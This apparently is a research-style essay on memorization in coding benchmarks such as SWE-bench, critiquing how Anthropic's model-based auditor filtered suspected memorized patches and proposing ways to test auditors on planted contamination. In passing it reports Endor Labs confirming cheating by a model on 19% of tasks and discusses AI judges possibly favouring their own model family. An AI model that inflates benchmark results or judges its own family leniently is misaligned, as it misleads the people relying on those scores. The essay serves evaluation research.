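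The error in the Bayes example can also go the other way, making the score too high. If 40% of independent solvers would write a certain patch but the auditor estimates that only 2% would, it reports 0.92 when the correct score is 0.36. An auditor unfamiliar with a project's conventions could easily make this mistake.

Long exact matches are also not always reliable evidence of memorization. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of passages that models still completed word for word after researchers had filtered them from the training data. One is a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office, which a model can continue from general knowledge. Code also contains predictable text, such as software licences, which *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found were prominent among the passages a small OLMo model could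 complete. Many projects put a licence notice in a comment at the top of every file, so a rule that looks for copied comments could flag any patch that creates a new file.

Training on similar material can also look like training on the text itself. When Banaei and colleagues added arXiv papers to the training data, arXiv papers they had left out also became more predictable. The papers left out gained 0.042 per token on a logarithmic scale, and including a paper added only a further 0.023. Likewise, a model trained on a lot of Django code may write new Django code in a style that an outsider mistakes for recall.

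A sibling trained on the same projects as the audited model is less likely to mistake a project's conventions for memorization, but more likely to clear a memorized fix. When a sibling clears a patch that an outside auditor flags, either could be right, and a programmer who knows the project could check whether its conventions explain the match. If both auditors have memorized the fix and rate it as obvious, both will clear the patch, and no disagreement will prompt anyone to check it.

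## What a score recomputed without flagged problems can show

When an auditor misses a memorized fix, the problem stays in the benchmark and keeps raising the score. Anthropic removed the problems its auditor had flagged, found that Mythos Preview still led Opus 4.6 by a wide margin, and concluded that memorization does not explain the lead. That inference is sound only if the auditor caught most of the memorized problems, which the recomputed scores alone can't show.

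### A worked example

In an invented benchmark of 500 problems, a new model has memorized the solutions to 100 and always passes those. It passes 80% of the other 400, so its headline score is (100 + 320) / 500, or 84%.

Suppose a model scores 84% on a 500-problem benchmark by solving all 100 problems it memorized and 80% of the other 400. If an auditor flags half of the memorized problems and 5% of the rest, 50 memorized problems and 380 others remain, and the score falls to (50 + 304) / 430, or 82.3%. If the auditor can't recognize memorization and flags 10% of both groups, the score stays at (90 + 288) / 450, or 84%. An unchanged score is therefore equally consistent with a benchmark that has no memorized problems and an auditor that can't recognize them.

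An older model that has memorized nothing might also pass 80% of the 400 ordinary problems, but only 20% of the 100 that the new model memorized. The new model would then lead by 16 points, all of them due to memorization.

| Share of memorized problems flagged | Share of other problems flagged | New model | Older model | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 84.0% | 68.0% | 16.0 |
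| 10% | 10% | 84.0% | 68.0% | 16.0 |
| 50% | 5% | 82.3% | 73.0% | 9.3 |
| 80% | 5% | 81.0% | 77.0% | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |

With an auditor that catches half of the memorized problems, more than nine points of an entirely spurious lead survive.

Even with perfect filtering, the new model's score without memory could be between 64% and 84%, depending on how many of the 100 problems it could have solved unaided.

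Real contamination also doesn't guarantee that a model will pass a problem. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small Qwen model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 clean examples. The score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on the 2025 AIME but did not change on another mathematics contest.

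The same arithmetic shows roughly what share of memorized problems Anthropic's auditor would have to miss for memorization to explain Mythos Preview's whole lead. On SWE-bench Verified, that lead is 13.1 points, or about 66 problems. At the 0.7 threshold, 425 to 460 problems remained, and the lead on them was at least 9.6 points, or at least 41 problems. If the two models were otherwise equal, the auditor must have missed at least 62% of the memorized problems that produced the lead. The equivalent figures are about 54% for Multilingual and 73% for Pro.

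An auditor could be that poor, especially if Mythos Preview reworded what it remembered. But memorization could explain part of the lead at a much lower miss rate. If the filter reduced the Verified lead only by removing memorization, a miss rate of 25% could be enough for memorization to account for half of the original lead.

### What a threshold sweep tests

Anthropic recalculated the pass rates at every threshold, which rules out the suspicion that it picked a convenient one. The sweep does not test whether the auditor's scores track memorization. If they don't, every threshold removes a random set of problems, and the pass rates stay level apart from noise. Fifty thresholds are also not fifty independent tests, because they all use the same scores.

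A stricter threshold can even raise the share of memorized problems in the remaining set. Suppose the auditor in the example has also memorized many of the fixes, so it rates the answers to 60 of the 100 memorized problems as obvious and gives those problems a score of 0.1. It scores the other 40 above 0.7. Of the 400 ordinary problems, 200 score 0.1, 180 fall in between and 20 score above 0.7. The new model's pass rate on the remaining problems is 82.7% at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.1 it is 84.6%, higher than the headline score, because memorized problems make up 23% of the remaining set, compared with 20% of the full benchmark.

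In *anthropic-error*, K. Matthew Dupree (kmdupr33) simulated a case where memorization explains the new model's whole lead. The older model solves about 80% of 500 problems. The new one solves the same problems and, from memory, half of those the older model failed. The auditor raises its memorization score by 0.1 to 0.65 for each memorized solution. When Dupree filters each model's problems by that model's own scores, the lead hardly changes.

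Anthropic, however, removes a problem for every model if any model's patch looks suspicious. Putting that rule into the same simulation changes the expected result a good deal:

| Threshold | New model | Older model, filtered separately | Lead in points | Older model, Anthropic's rule | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (all problems) | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 | 80.0% | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 89.4% | 80.0% | 9.4 | 84.9% | 4.5 |
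| 0.5 | 89.2% | 80.0% | 9.2 | 86.5% | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 89.0% | 80.0% | 9.0 | 88.1% | 0.9 |

So the simulation is a weaker criticism of Anthropic than it first appears. If the lead came only from memorization and the auditor gave memorized solutions clearly higher scores, the lead should nearly vanish at strict thresholds. Anthropic reports a substantial lead across the whole range of thresholds, which is real evidence against that combination. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the lead comes from memorized fixes that the auditor scores no higher than other solutions.

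### One suspicious patch out of fifteen

False alarms alone could account for everything that Anthropic's filter removed at the 0.7 threshold. With 15 patches per problem and independent errors, a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% to 1.1% per patch would remove the same 8% to 15% of problems even if no solution were memorized. If the false alarms fall at random, they also leave the pass rates unchanged, so the curves look reassuringly flat.

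False alarms remove more of the benchmark as more models are compared. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, comparing three models with five attempts each would remove 14% of the benchmark, and comparing ten would remove 39%.

*Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026), like Anthropic, counts an item as contaminated if any of the audited models trained on it. Its method calibrates each model's score for an item and combines the results across models to select one shared subset, with a provable limit on how much contamination remains. The guarantee depends on calibration items that are statistically interchangeable with the benchmark's own. Anthropic describes no such calibration, and without it, the amount of contamination left in a shared subset depends on the auditor's accuracy, which is unmeasured.

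### Why flagged problems are not a random sample

A gold patch passes the tests by construction, so a patch that closely matches it will probably pass too. If the auditor flags patches for that resemblance, removing the flagged problems can lower the score even without memorization. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and passes 400 of 500 problems. The auditor wrongly flags 10% of the passing patches, because they resemble the gold patch, and only 2% of the failing ones. Removing those 42 problems lowers the score from 80% to 78.6% (360/458).

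Some tests make honest solutions more likely to match the gold patch. Of the 138 difficult Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that enforce particular implementation details and reject other working solutions. Every patch that passes such a test shares those details with the gold patch. This puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, because it passes more problems than the older models and so has more chances to produce a match. Part of the 3.5 points that its lead lost may therefore have come from honest solutions.

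Flagged problems may also differ in difficulty from the rest. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear verbatim in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. On a benchmark where this is true, removing contaminated items leaves a harder test and lowers every model's score. The argument applies less well to SWE-bench, where both easy and hard fixes are public.

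*Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a similar adjusted score, warns that comparing flagged problems with unflagged ones of equal difficulty can be circular. Matching problems by difficulty requires uncontaminated reference models, and that is the assumption being audited. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 can't serve as reference models for Mythos Preview because Anthropic says they may have memorized some of the problems.

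Clean reference models are scarce. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared models that could have seen a benchmark with models trained before its release. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no unexposed model. Among 69 older models, the unexposed ones were few and weak. The estimated effect of exposure on scores for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, changed sign depending on how the researchers averaged it. The estimate was stable only when the exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

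The same paper's title gives a reason to discount Anthropic's observation that filtering leaves Mythos Preview's ranking unchanged. If contamination rarely reorders models, the ranking would usually stay the same after filtering even if the scores were contaminated.

A control helps even when researchers can't match problems for difficulty. *CleanScore* (2026) reports that uncontaminated models scored about 21 points higher on original items from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, than on paraphrases, so contamination could not explain the gap. Similarly, the change in a model's score after filtering should be compared with the change that the same filter causes for a model known to have memorized nothing.

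### Reading Anthropic's curves

In Anthropic's curves, the older models' pass rates fall as flagged problems are added back, while Mythos Preview's stays roughly level. If its lead over Opus 4.6 on Verified narrowed by the full 3.5 points at a threshold of 0.7, then it led by between 33 and 53 points on the removed problems, which the auditor rated most likely to be memorized, and by 9.6 points on the rest.

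Anthropic accepts that memorization of some harder problems would fit this pattern. The pattern could also arise because the flagged problems are hard and Mythos Preview is a much better programmer. Improvements often show most on hard problems, since every model already passes the easy ones.

Ability alone does not easily explain the level curve, though, because even a better programmer should pass fewer of the hard problems than of the easy ones. A score near 94% on Verified leaves little room for a visible decline, but the score on Pro leaves plenty. Memorization would explain why Mythos Preview did as well on the flagged problems as on the rest. The selection effect would also explain it, because a problem flagged through one of Mythos Preview's own matching patches is probably one that it passed. The new model in Dupree's simulation also stays level while the older one declines, so memorization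 would produce this shape, but it is not the only thing that would.

Anthropic already has data that could help settle this, because it ran five attempts per problem. If Mythos Preview solved a flagged problem in another attempt with clearly different code, it probably did not need the gold patch. If its only successes on flagged problems closely matched the gold patch, memorization would be much more likely. Anthropic has not published this breakdown.

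The Pro curve also has problems. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis of the model's results, extracted numbers from the published charts and found a median memorization probability of 42% on Pro and 35% on Verified. Pro's higher median is surprising because its creators had tried to limit contamination. The analysis concludes that either Mythos Preview's training data contained more Pro solutions than expected or the estimates are unreliable. A milder possibility is that the scoring method raises Pro's median, since each problem takes its highest score from 15 patches and Pro's longer fixes offer more places for a match.

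However, if the scores are accurate probabilities and half of the Pro problems score 0.42 or more, at least one model memorized a solution to at least 21% of the benchmark. The filter, with its 0.7 threshold, removes at most 15%, so either the scores are too high or the filtered set still contains a fair number of memorized problems.

The analysis also points out that the Pro chart implies a headline score of 84.8% for Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's table gives 77.8%, although the caption says the two should match. The seven-point gap is twice the largest change Anthropic reports from filtering, and the Pro curve deserves less weight than the other two until someone explains the gap.

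Another argument in the analysis does not depend on the auditor. OpenAI's audit found about 82 Verified tasks with serious flaws, which suggests a fair maximum of 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of those tasks. A model might exceed this maximum fairly, because OpenAI called the flawed tasks extremely difficult *or* impossible, and a model can sometimes guess an unstated name. Still, it would be useful to know how many of the 82 tasks Anthropic's auditor flagged.

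Anthropic gave readers even less to interpret for Claude Opus 4.7. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote to the launch announcement in which Anthropic says the model's margin over Opus 4.6 "holds" when problems with signs of memorization are excluded. "Holds" could describe a margin that stayed the same or one that shrank by half. The post also objects that Anthropic reported 64.3% on Pro without identifying the flagged problems.

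### Gains on internal benchmarks

The gains Anthropic cites on its internal benchmarks are better evidence than the filtered scores because they don't depend on the auditor's judgment. If the gains are as described, they show that the model became better at coding and that memorization can't fully explain its improved scores.

Results on internal benchmarks don't show how much of the SWE-bench gain is real. Suppose Mythos Preview gained ten points on an internal benchmark and 13.1 on Verified. The extra 3.1 points could come from memorization, or the internal tasks could be harder to improve on. Memorization could also account for more than 3.1 points, if a model with the same ability but no memorized solutions would have gained only five on Verified. Outsiders can't begin this comparison without the internal scores and some description of the tasks.

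Public results are mixed. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that the model was one or two months ahead of the industry trend on general capability, three months ahead on Pro and ten months ahead on Verified. The lead on Verified is consistent with memorization, but it is partly due to the long plateau in earlier scores. Memorized solutions can't explain Mythos Preview's 55-point lead over Opus 4.6 on the 2026 mathematical olympiad, but that gain is in writing proofs.

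Gains on unseen problems also vary a lot from test to test. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic compares Mythos Preview with the later Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview led 43.0% to 34.0% on RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level mathematics problems, but trailed 68.7% to 71.8% on 71 problems from research papers from March and April 2026. It led Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points on Verified and by 8.6 on Pro.

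## Conflicts of interest when a lab audits its own models

Anthropic decides which SWE-bench results to publish, and high scores help it sell Claude. This conflict of interest is separate from any bias in the auditor. Even if the auditor identified every memorized patch without a mistake, Anthropic could put the unfiltered score in its headline table and mention the filtered one in a footnote, or not at all. Replacing the Claude auditor with Gemini might reduce bias toward Claude models, but Anthropic would still choose which scores to report and where.

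The judge's bias can favor a different result from the one the company wants. For the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 compare different models' work on 294 finance tasks. A judge with a strong self-preference would have favored Opus 4.8, while Anthropic had a commercial reason to want the new model to win. Opus 4.8 preferred the new model's work to its own in 74% of comparisons. Self-preference is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but Anthropic also wrote the tasks, chose the judge and decided to publish the outcome.

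### What the lab decides

A memorization audit involves at least seven decisions that can affect how good a model looks.

| Decision | What Anthropic did for Mythos Preview | How a lab could use it to flatter a model |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Used a Claude model it did not name | Choose one that misses reworded solutions |
| Prompt | Did not publish it | Excuse more matches as what any competent solver would write |
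| Threshold | Showed the full range and singled out 0.7 | Single out the cutoff with the widest lead |
| Models compared | Used two older Claude models | Leave out a rival that would gain from the filter |
| Headline score | Kept the flagged problems in | Report the filtered result less prominently |
| Details published | Gave charts and a few figures | Withhold what outsiders need to recompute them |
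| Benchmarks reported | Kept SWE-bench and dropped MMMU-Pro | Drop tests on which the model did badly |

Anthropic gave up one of these opportunities by showing every threshold. The choice of auditor and prompt may matter more, because a lab can use it to get a flattering result without any dishonest verdicts. Suppose a lab tries five reasonable prompts, and the filtered lead across such prompts averages 8 points with a standard deviation of 2. If the results vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the largest of the five leads will average about 10.3 points. A lab that published only that result would exaggerate the lead by more than 2 points on average.

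There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but it did not explain how it arrived at its prompt, so readers can't rule it out. A lab could remove the doubt by committing to an auditor and prompt before it screens a new model, and by publishing the result whatever it is.

### Disclosure from one release to the next

Anthropic described its SWE-bench screening in most detail for Mythos Preview. About a week after announcing that model, it released Claude Opus 4.7 and gave the memorization result in two sentences, in a footnote to the launch post. Later cards contain even less detail about the screening.

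| Release in 2026 | Score on Pro | Gain in points | What Anthropic disclosed about SWE-bench memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 77.8% | 24.4 over Opus 4.6 | Method, curves and the share of problems removed |
| Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 10.9 over Opus 4.6 | The screens flagged some problems, and the margin "holds" without them |
| Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 4.9 over Opus 4.7 | A reference to the Mythos Preview card |
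| Mythos 5 | 80.3% | 2.5 over Mythos Preview | The same reference |
| Sonnet 5 | 63.2% | 5.1 over Sonnet 4.6 | The same reference |
| Fable 5.1 | 81.2% | 1.2 over Fable 5 | Nothing in the SWE-bench section |

Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 cards cite a section that has results only for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic screened the newer models and found nothing remarkable, or didn't screen them.

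Screening matters more for these later releases because their gains are smaller. Losing up to 3.5 points at the 0.7 threshold could not have erased Mythos Preview's 24.4-point lead on Pro, but a 3.5-point loss would more than erase Mythos 5's gain of 2.5 or Fable 5.1's gain of 1.2. The filter might well have a smaller effect on two models so closely related, since they may have memorized mostly the same fixes, but only filtered scores for those models would show whether it does.

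Anthropic also changed its description of Pro. In the Opus 4.8 card, it still wrote that the benchmark had "no public ground-truth leakage". In the Mythos 5 card in June, it wrote "reduced" leakage, which is more accurate. In the Fable 5.1 card of September 1, it no longer mentions leakage when describing Pro or lists SWE-bench Verified. There are ordinary reasons to drop Verified, since Mythos 5 had already reached 95.5% and OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark in February.

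In the September card, Anthropic was candid about possible contamination in another test. It tested the model on mathematics problems drawn from June 2026 papers, warned that the training data might include some of those papers, and admitted that it had not checked. Its silence about SWE-bench may therefore reflect less interest in an old benchmark more than a wish to hide something, although it still listed Pro first in its table of results.

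That table also shows how much the choice of comparison figure can matter. It lists Fable 5.1 at 89.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual and the previous generation, "Fable 5/Mythos 5", at 86.6%, a gain of 2.5 points. But Anthropic's June card reported 92.2% for Mythos 5, which is 3.1 points higher than the new model's score. The 86.6% may be the score of Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards, or it may come from a new run.

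### Flagged problems in the headline score

Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out within two weeks of each other, with published SWE-bench Pro scores of 64.3% and 58.6%. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* argues that this 5.7-point margin isn't real, because Anthropic's figure includes problems that its own screens had flagged. The footnote doesn't address this objection because it compares Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, while many customers want to know how Opus 4.7 compares with GPT-5.5.

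Calling the margin unreal goes too far, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how the filter would affect it. GPT-5.5 may have memorized fixes as well. According to the same post, OpenAI used its release notes to draw attention to Anthropic's footnote but didn't disclose whether GPT-5.5 showed similar signs of memorization.

A lab has good reasons to keep the full score in the headline. Other developers report results on all 731 problems, and a filtered score depends on an imperfect auditor. Under Anthropic's rule, it also depends on which models are in the comparison, so the same model's score could change with every release. A lab can still print the filtered score beside the full one.

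Withholding the list of flagged problems is harder to justify. With the list, OpenAI could rescore GPT-5.5 on the remaining problems within minutes. The problems and gold patches are already public, so naming the flagged problems would reveal almost nothing about Claude.

### Evidence against simple self-interest

Labs sometimes make choices that don't flatter them. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview's score on MMMU-Pro because the test's images had got into the training data, mostly through textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of crawled documents. Anthropic could have studied the test's charts separately, but it judged that results on those alone would be misleading.

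Two months earlier, Anthropic had included MMMU-Pro in the Opus 4.6 card and had even corrected a score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic may have given up an impressive result by omitting the benchmark for Mythos Preview, but outsiders can't know that without seeing the score. The explanation for the omission is better evidence of good faith than the omission itself, because Anthropic could have dropped the benchmark without comment and few readers would have guessed that the test images were in the training data.

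The decision to withhold MMMU-Pro also sets a standard for the other benchmarks, which is that Anthropic should report a score only if it can estimate the effect of contamination. It could do so for CharXiv and reported that score. SWE-bench meets the standard only if the auditor's verdicts are reliable enough to serve as an estimate, and Anthropic has not shown that they are.

The same card has a less-noticed example in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Anthropic's headline table gives Mythos Preview 82% and GPT-5.4 75.1%. With fixes to the tasks and more time allowed, Anthropic measured 92.1% and 75.3%. Mythos Preview's lead grew from 6.9 points to 16.8, but Anthropic left the new figures out of the headline table.

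Other companies have published results that reflect badly on their own products, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2 and Cursor did for Composer 2.5. A company that only wanted to make its models look good would have left these results out.

### Rivals and vendors have interests too

OpenAI's disclosure also implicated Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI was abandoning the benchmark at the time, so the disclosure did OpenAI little harm relative to its rivals. OpenAI's change of view on Pro invites similar suspicion. In Anthropic's April table, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on Pro and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4%. By June, Mythos 5 had 80.3% and GPT-5.5 had 58.6%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro a month later.

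The timing doesn't prove anything about motive, and OpenAI's own audit had found substantial evidence that many tasks were broken. The example shows why a rival's criticism needs as much checking as a lab's defense.

Cursor runs its own benchmark, CursorBench, so it stands to gain if developers lose confidence in public tests. Some of CursorBench's tasks come from the company's internal use of its product. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, has a similar interest.

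Endor Labs, a security company with its own leaderboard, tested Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38 of them (19%). It attributes nearly all of these cases to memorized fixes. Anthropic screened three models instead of one and removed 8% to 15% of each SWE-bench set using a threshold of 0.7. The figures come from different tasks and detection methods, so they don't show that Anthropic's auditor missed anything. But Anthropic has published no memorization rate for Fable 5 to compare with Endor Labs' figure.

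An outside auditor's stake in the result matters less when others can repeat the work. Anyone with access to a model can remove the change history from the test environment and run the benchmark again, as Cursor did. A verdict that a model memorized a fix, whether from Anthropic or Endor Labs, is harder to check unless the auditor publishes the patch and explains the verdict.

### What an outside auditor would need

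Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for Fable 5.1 itself. It does give outside testers access to its models, but mainly to assess serious risks. Some companies also run capability tests on Claude models and report the scores independently, as Cursor does with CursorBench. Checking a memorization screen would take more than access to the model. An outside auditor would need:

- every patch from every model in the comparison, with its test results
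- the name and version of the lab's auditor, its full prompt, and its score for each patch
- the work logs, to distinguish memorized fixes from downloaded ones
- a way to search the training data
- the right to publish its findings without the lab's approval.

Searching the training data is feasible, since Anthropic already does it. For CharXiv, it searched the entire pretraining text for exact matches to distinctive answers. An outside auditor could submit passages from gold patches and receive the number of matches without seeing the data. A match would show only that the model could have memorized a fix, but the results would still help the auditor interpret suspicious patches.

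Labs have legitimate reasons not to publish all of this. Publishing thousands of patches would put more solutions on the web, where they could contaminate future models and competitors could train on them. A confidential review would avoid both problems.

A much smaller disclosure would also help. Anthropic could publish the highest memorization score and the number of attempts each model passed for each of the 1,528 problems it screened. Anyone could then recompute the curves, investigate the unexplained gap in the Pro chart and count how many flagged problems had faulty tests. Checking whether the auditor's scores were right would still require the patches.

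### The White House audits

Outside auditors are about to start work at the largest labs, but apparently not on benchmark claims. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. In December the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments for each company:

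- By December 31, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

None of the five mentions benchmark scores or contamination. Each company also hires its own auditors, who have no deadline.

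An auditor could still be interested in benchmarks. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord includes internal controls for monitoring what models can do, and benchmark results are part of that evidence. But a safety auditor worries mainly that a lab will understate a dangerous ability, while a customer worries that it will overstate a useful one. A score inflated by memorization makes the model look more capable than it is, which would probably make a safety auditor more cautious and give them little reason to investigate.

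The government also reviews new models under a separate testing framework, which it declined to publish in August. Fortune quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework requires labs to account for contamination.

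## Testing an auditor on known contamination

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many memorized patches its auditor missed, and Anthropic may not know either. A lab can measure its auditor's miss rate by giving it patches that the lab knows a model reproduced from memory, and its false-alarm rate by giving it patches that the lab knows a model worked out for itself.

### Finding cases with known answers

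The surest way to get memorized patches is to train a model on chosen benchmark tasks and their fixes, then have it solve those tasks. Patches that a model recites when prompted, as in OpenAI's probe, take less work to collect. But a model recites what it has memorized best, so an auditor tested only on recited patches will seem to miss fewer memorized patches than it really does.

Tasks published after the model's training cutoff are an obvious source of independent patches. The model can't have memorized their fixes, but new tasks also differ from old ones in ways unrelated to memory. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in WikiMIA, a test collection that labeled Wikipedia articles as seen or unseen according to a model's cutoff date. Other researchers found that clues to an article's age were enough to separate the two groups. An auditor could similarly do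 well just by noticing that an issue mentions a recent version of Django.

Tests of the detection method CoDeC show how much the choice of negative cases matters. CoDeC measures how a model's confidence in a text changes after the model has read other examples from the same dataset. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), which proposed the method, used negative cases published after the models' training sets came out. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tested it on closely matched texts, half of which the models had trained on, in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026). CoDeC flagged all 32 samples, so its accuracy was 50%. That figure alone would not reveal that its miss rate was zero and its false-alarm rate was 100%.

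The tasks the model trains on and the tasks left out should therefore come from one pool, split at random. The pool should be newer than the model's existing training data, or the model may already know the tasks left out. SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues, could supply the pool. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026 in a different experiment because they were newer than the models under test.

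*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) recommends training a classifier on the text of the cases alone as a further check. If the classifier can tell the two groups apart, an auditor could too, without detecting any memorization. When the groups came from different collections, the classifier scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. When they came from a random split of one collection, it scored between 0.48 and 0.54.

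The best comparison is with a copy of the model that gets the same extra training without the planted tasks. For each planted task, the auditor then scores a patch from the model trained on the fix and a patch from the copy. The issue and the gold patch are the same for both, so a short fix or an odd project convention can't explain a difference in the scores.

Planting a fix doesn't guarantee that the model memorized it. If the model solves an easy task without using its memory, an auditor that clears the patch is right, and the test shouldn't count this as a miss. If the twin fails a task 20 times and the planted model passes on its first attempt, the planted model almost certainly used its memory. A tester can calculate the miss rate on such tasks only, although they will be harder than average.

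### A protocol

A full test could run as follows:

1. Collect several hundred tasks newer than the model's training data, and have programmers check that the tests are fair.
2. Assign each task by lot to appear 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times in the extra training data, and train a twin without any of them.
3. Have both models attempt every task as often as in a real audit, with the web and the change history blocked to rule out runtime retrieval.
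4. Remove the models' names, put all patches into the same formatting and shuffle them.
5. Have the auditor score every patch, using the prompt, the model version and the rule for combining attempts from the real audit.
6. Report both error rates at every threshold and each level of exposure, with confidence intervals.

A lab should improve its prompt on tasks other than the test cases, since a prompt adjusted to the test cases will look better than it is. For this reason, Shihab and colleagues use three separate sets: one to train a detector, one to estimate how well it will work, and one for the final test.

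The tester also has to decide whether the auditor should have seen the fixes in training. New tasks test an auditor that has never seen the fixes, whereas Anthropic's auditor had probably seen many of the fixes it was judging. The tester could score the same patches with two copies of the auditor, only one of which has trained on the planted tasks. The difference between their miss rates would directly measure any blind spot caused by shared training data.

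### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a test yields 60 tasks with memorized patches and 200 with only independent ones. The results below are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Threshold | Memorized tasks missed | Miss rate | Independent tasks flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33 of 60 | 55% (42–67%) | 1 of 200 | 0.5% (0.1–3%) |
| 0.7 | 18 of 60 | 30% (20–42%) | 4 of 200 | 2% (1–5%) |
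| 0.5 | 9 of 60 | 15% (8–26%) | 16 of 200 | 8% (5–13%) |
| 0.3 | 3 of 60 | 5% (2–14%) | 50 of 200 | 25% (20–31%) |

With a table like this, a reader could judge whether 0.7 is the high-recall setting Anthropic says it is. In this example it isn't, because the auditor misses almost a third of the memorized tasks.

An auditor that catches all 60 planted cases could still have a miss rate of about 5%, since an auditor with that miss rate would catch all 60 with a probability of 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. In general, the upper limit on the error rate after a perfect result is about three divided by the number of cases, so showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

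The test cases have to be separate tasks. Shihab and colleagues treat all of a model's attempts at one item as a single observation. Fifteen patches for each of 20 tasks make 300 patches, but because errors tend to recur within a task, they may provide little more evidence than 20 separate cases.

The same researchers give a formula for how many items an audit needs to detect that a benchmark is contaminated at all, using a detector's average score:

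```
items needed ≈ (2.486 / (share of items seen × e))²
```

Here e is the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. The constant 2.486 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If a model has seen 10% of the items and e is 1, the audit needs about 618 items, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

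The formula prescribed too few items for small audits. In nine tests that passed the researchers' validity checks, the prescribed number gave between a 1% and 74% chance of detecting contamination, instead of the intended 80%. An audit that finds "no evidence" of contamination may therefore have tested too few items.

### Correcting the number of flagged problems

Once a lab knows its auditor's error rates, it can estimate how many problems were really memorized. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. For a memorization audit it becomes:

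```
memorized share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)
```

Suppose an auditor flags 12% of the 1,528 problems that Anthropic screened, and that it has the invented error rates for a threshold of 0.7, which are a 30% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. The estimated share of memorized problems is then (0.12 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.02), or 14.7%, with a confidence interval of about 10% to 19%. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead, the estimate would be 3.3%. The 8% to 15% that Anthropic's filter removed is therefore compatible with very different amounts of memorization.

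The lab would need to measure the auditor's error rates separately for each subject model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 11.5 and 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 21.8 and 33.0 points behind. Both judges were especially bad at recognizing Gemma's wrong answers, so using shared error rates made the comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

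An auditor's results on patches by Opus 4.6 would therefore not be enough to correct its count of memorized patches for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview is better at rewording what it remembers, the auditor will miss more of its memorized patches, and the comparison between the two models will favor Mythos Preview.

### A crossed design for family leniency

An auditor might miss 30% of the memorized patches from its own family and only 18% of those from another family. The auditor may be more lenient toward its own family, or models in that family may reword memorized patches more. To tell which, a tester can have auditors from both families score the same patches. In the formula below, m(j,k) is the miss rate of an auditor from family j on memorized patches by a model from family k. The miss rates are invented.

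| Auditor | Patches by family A | Patches by family B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From family A | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| From family B | 26% | 22% | 4 |
| From family C | 35% | 27% | 8 |

```
[m(A,A) − m(A,B)] − [m(B,A) − m(B,B)] = (30 − 18) − (26 − 22) = 8 points
```

Subtracting within a row removes the auditor's general strictness. Subtracting one row from the other removes the difference in difficulty between the two families' patches, which matters because even auditor B misses more of family A's patches. The remaining 8 points are the sum of each auditor's leniency toward its own family.

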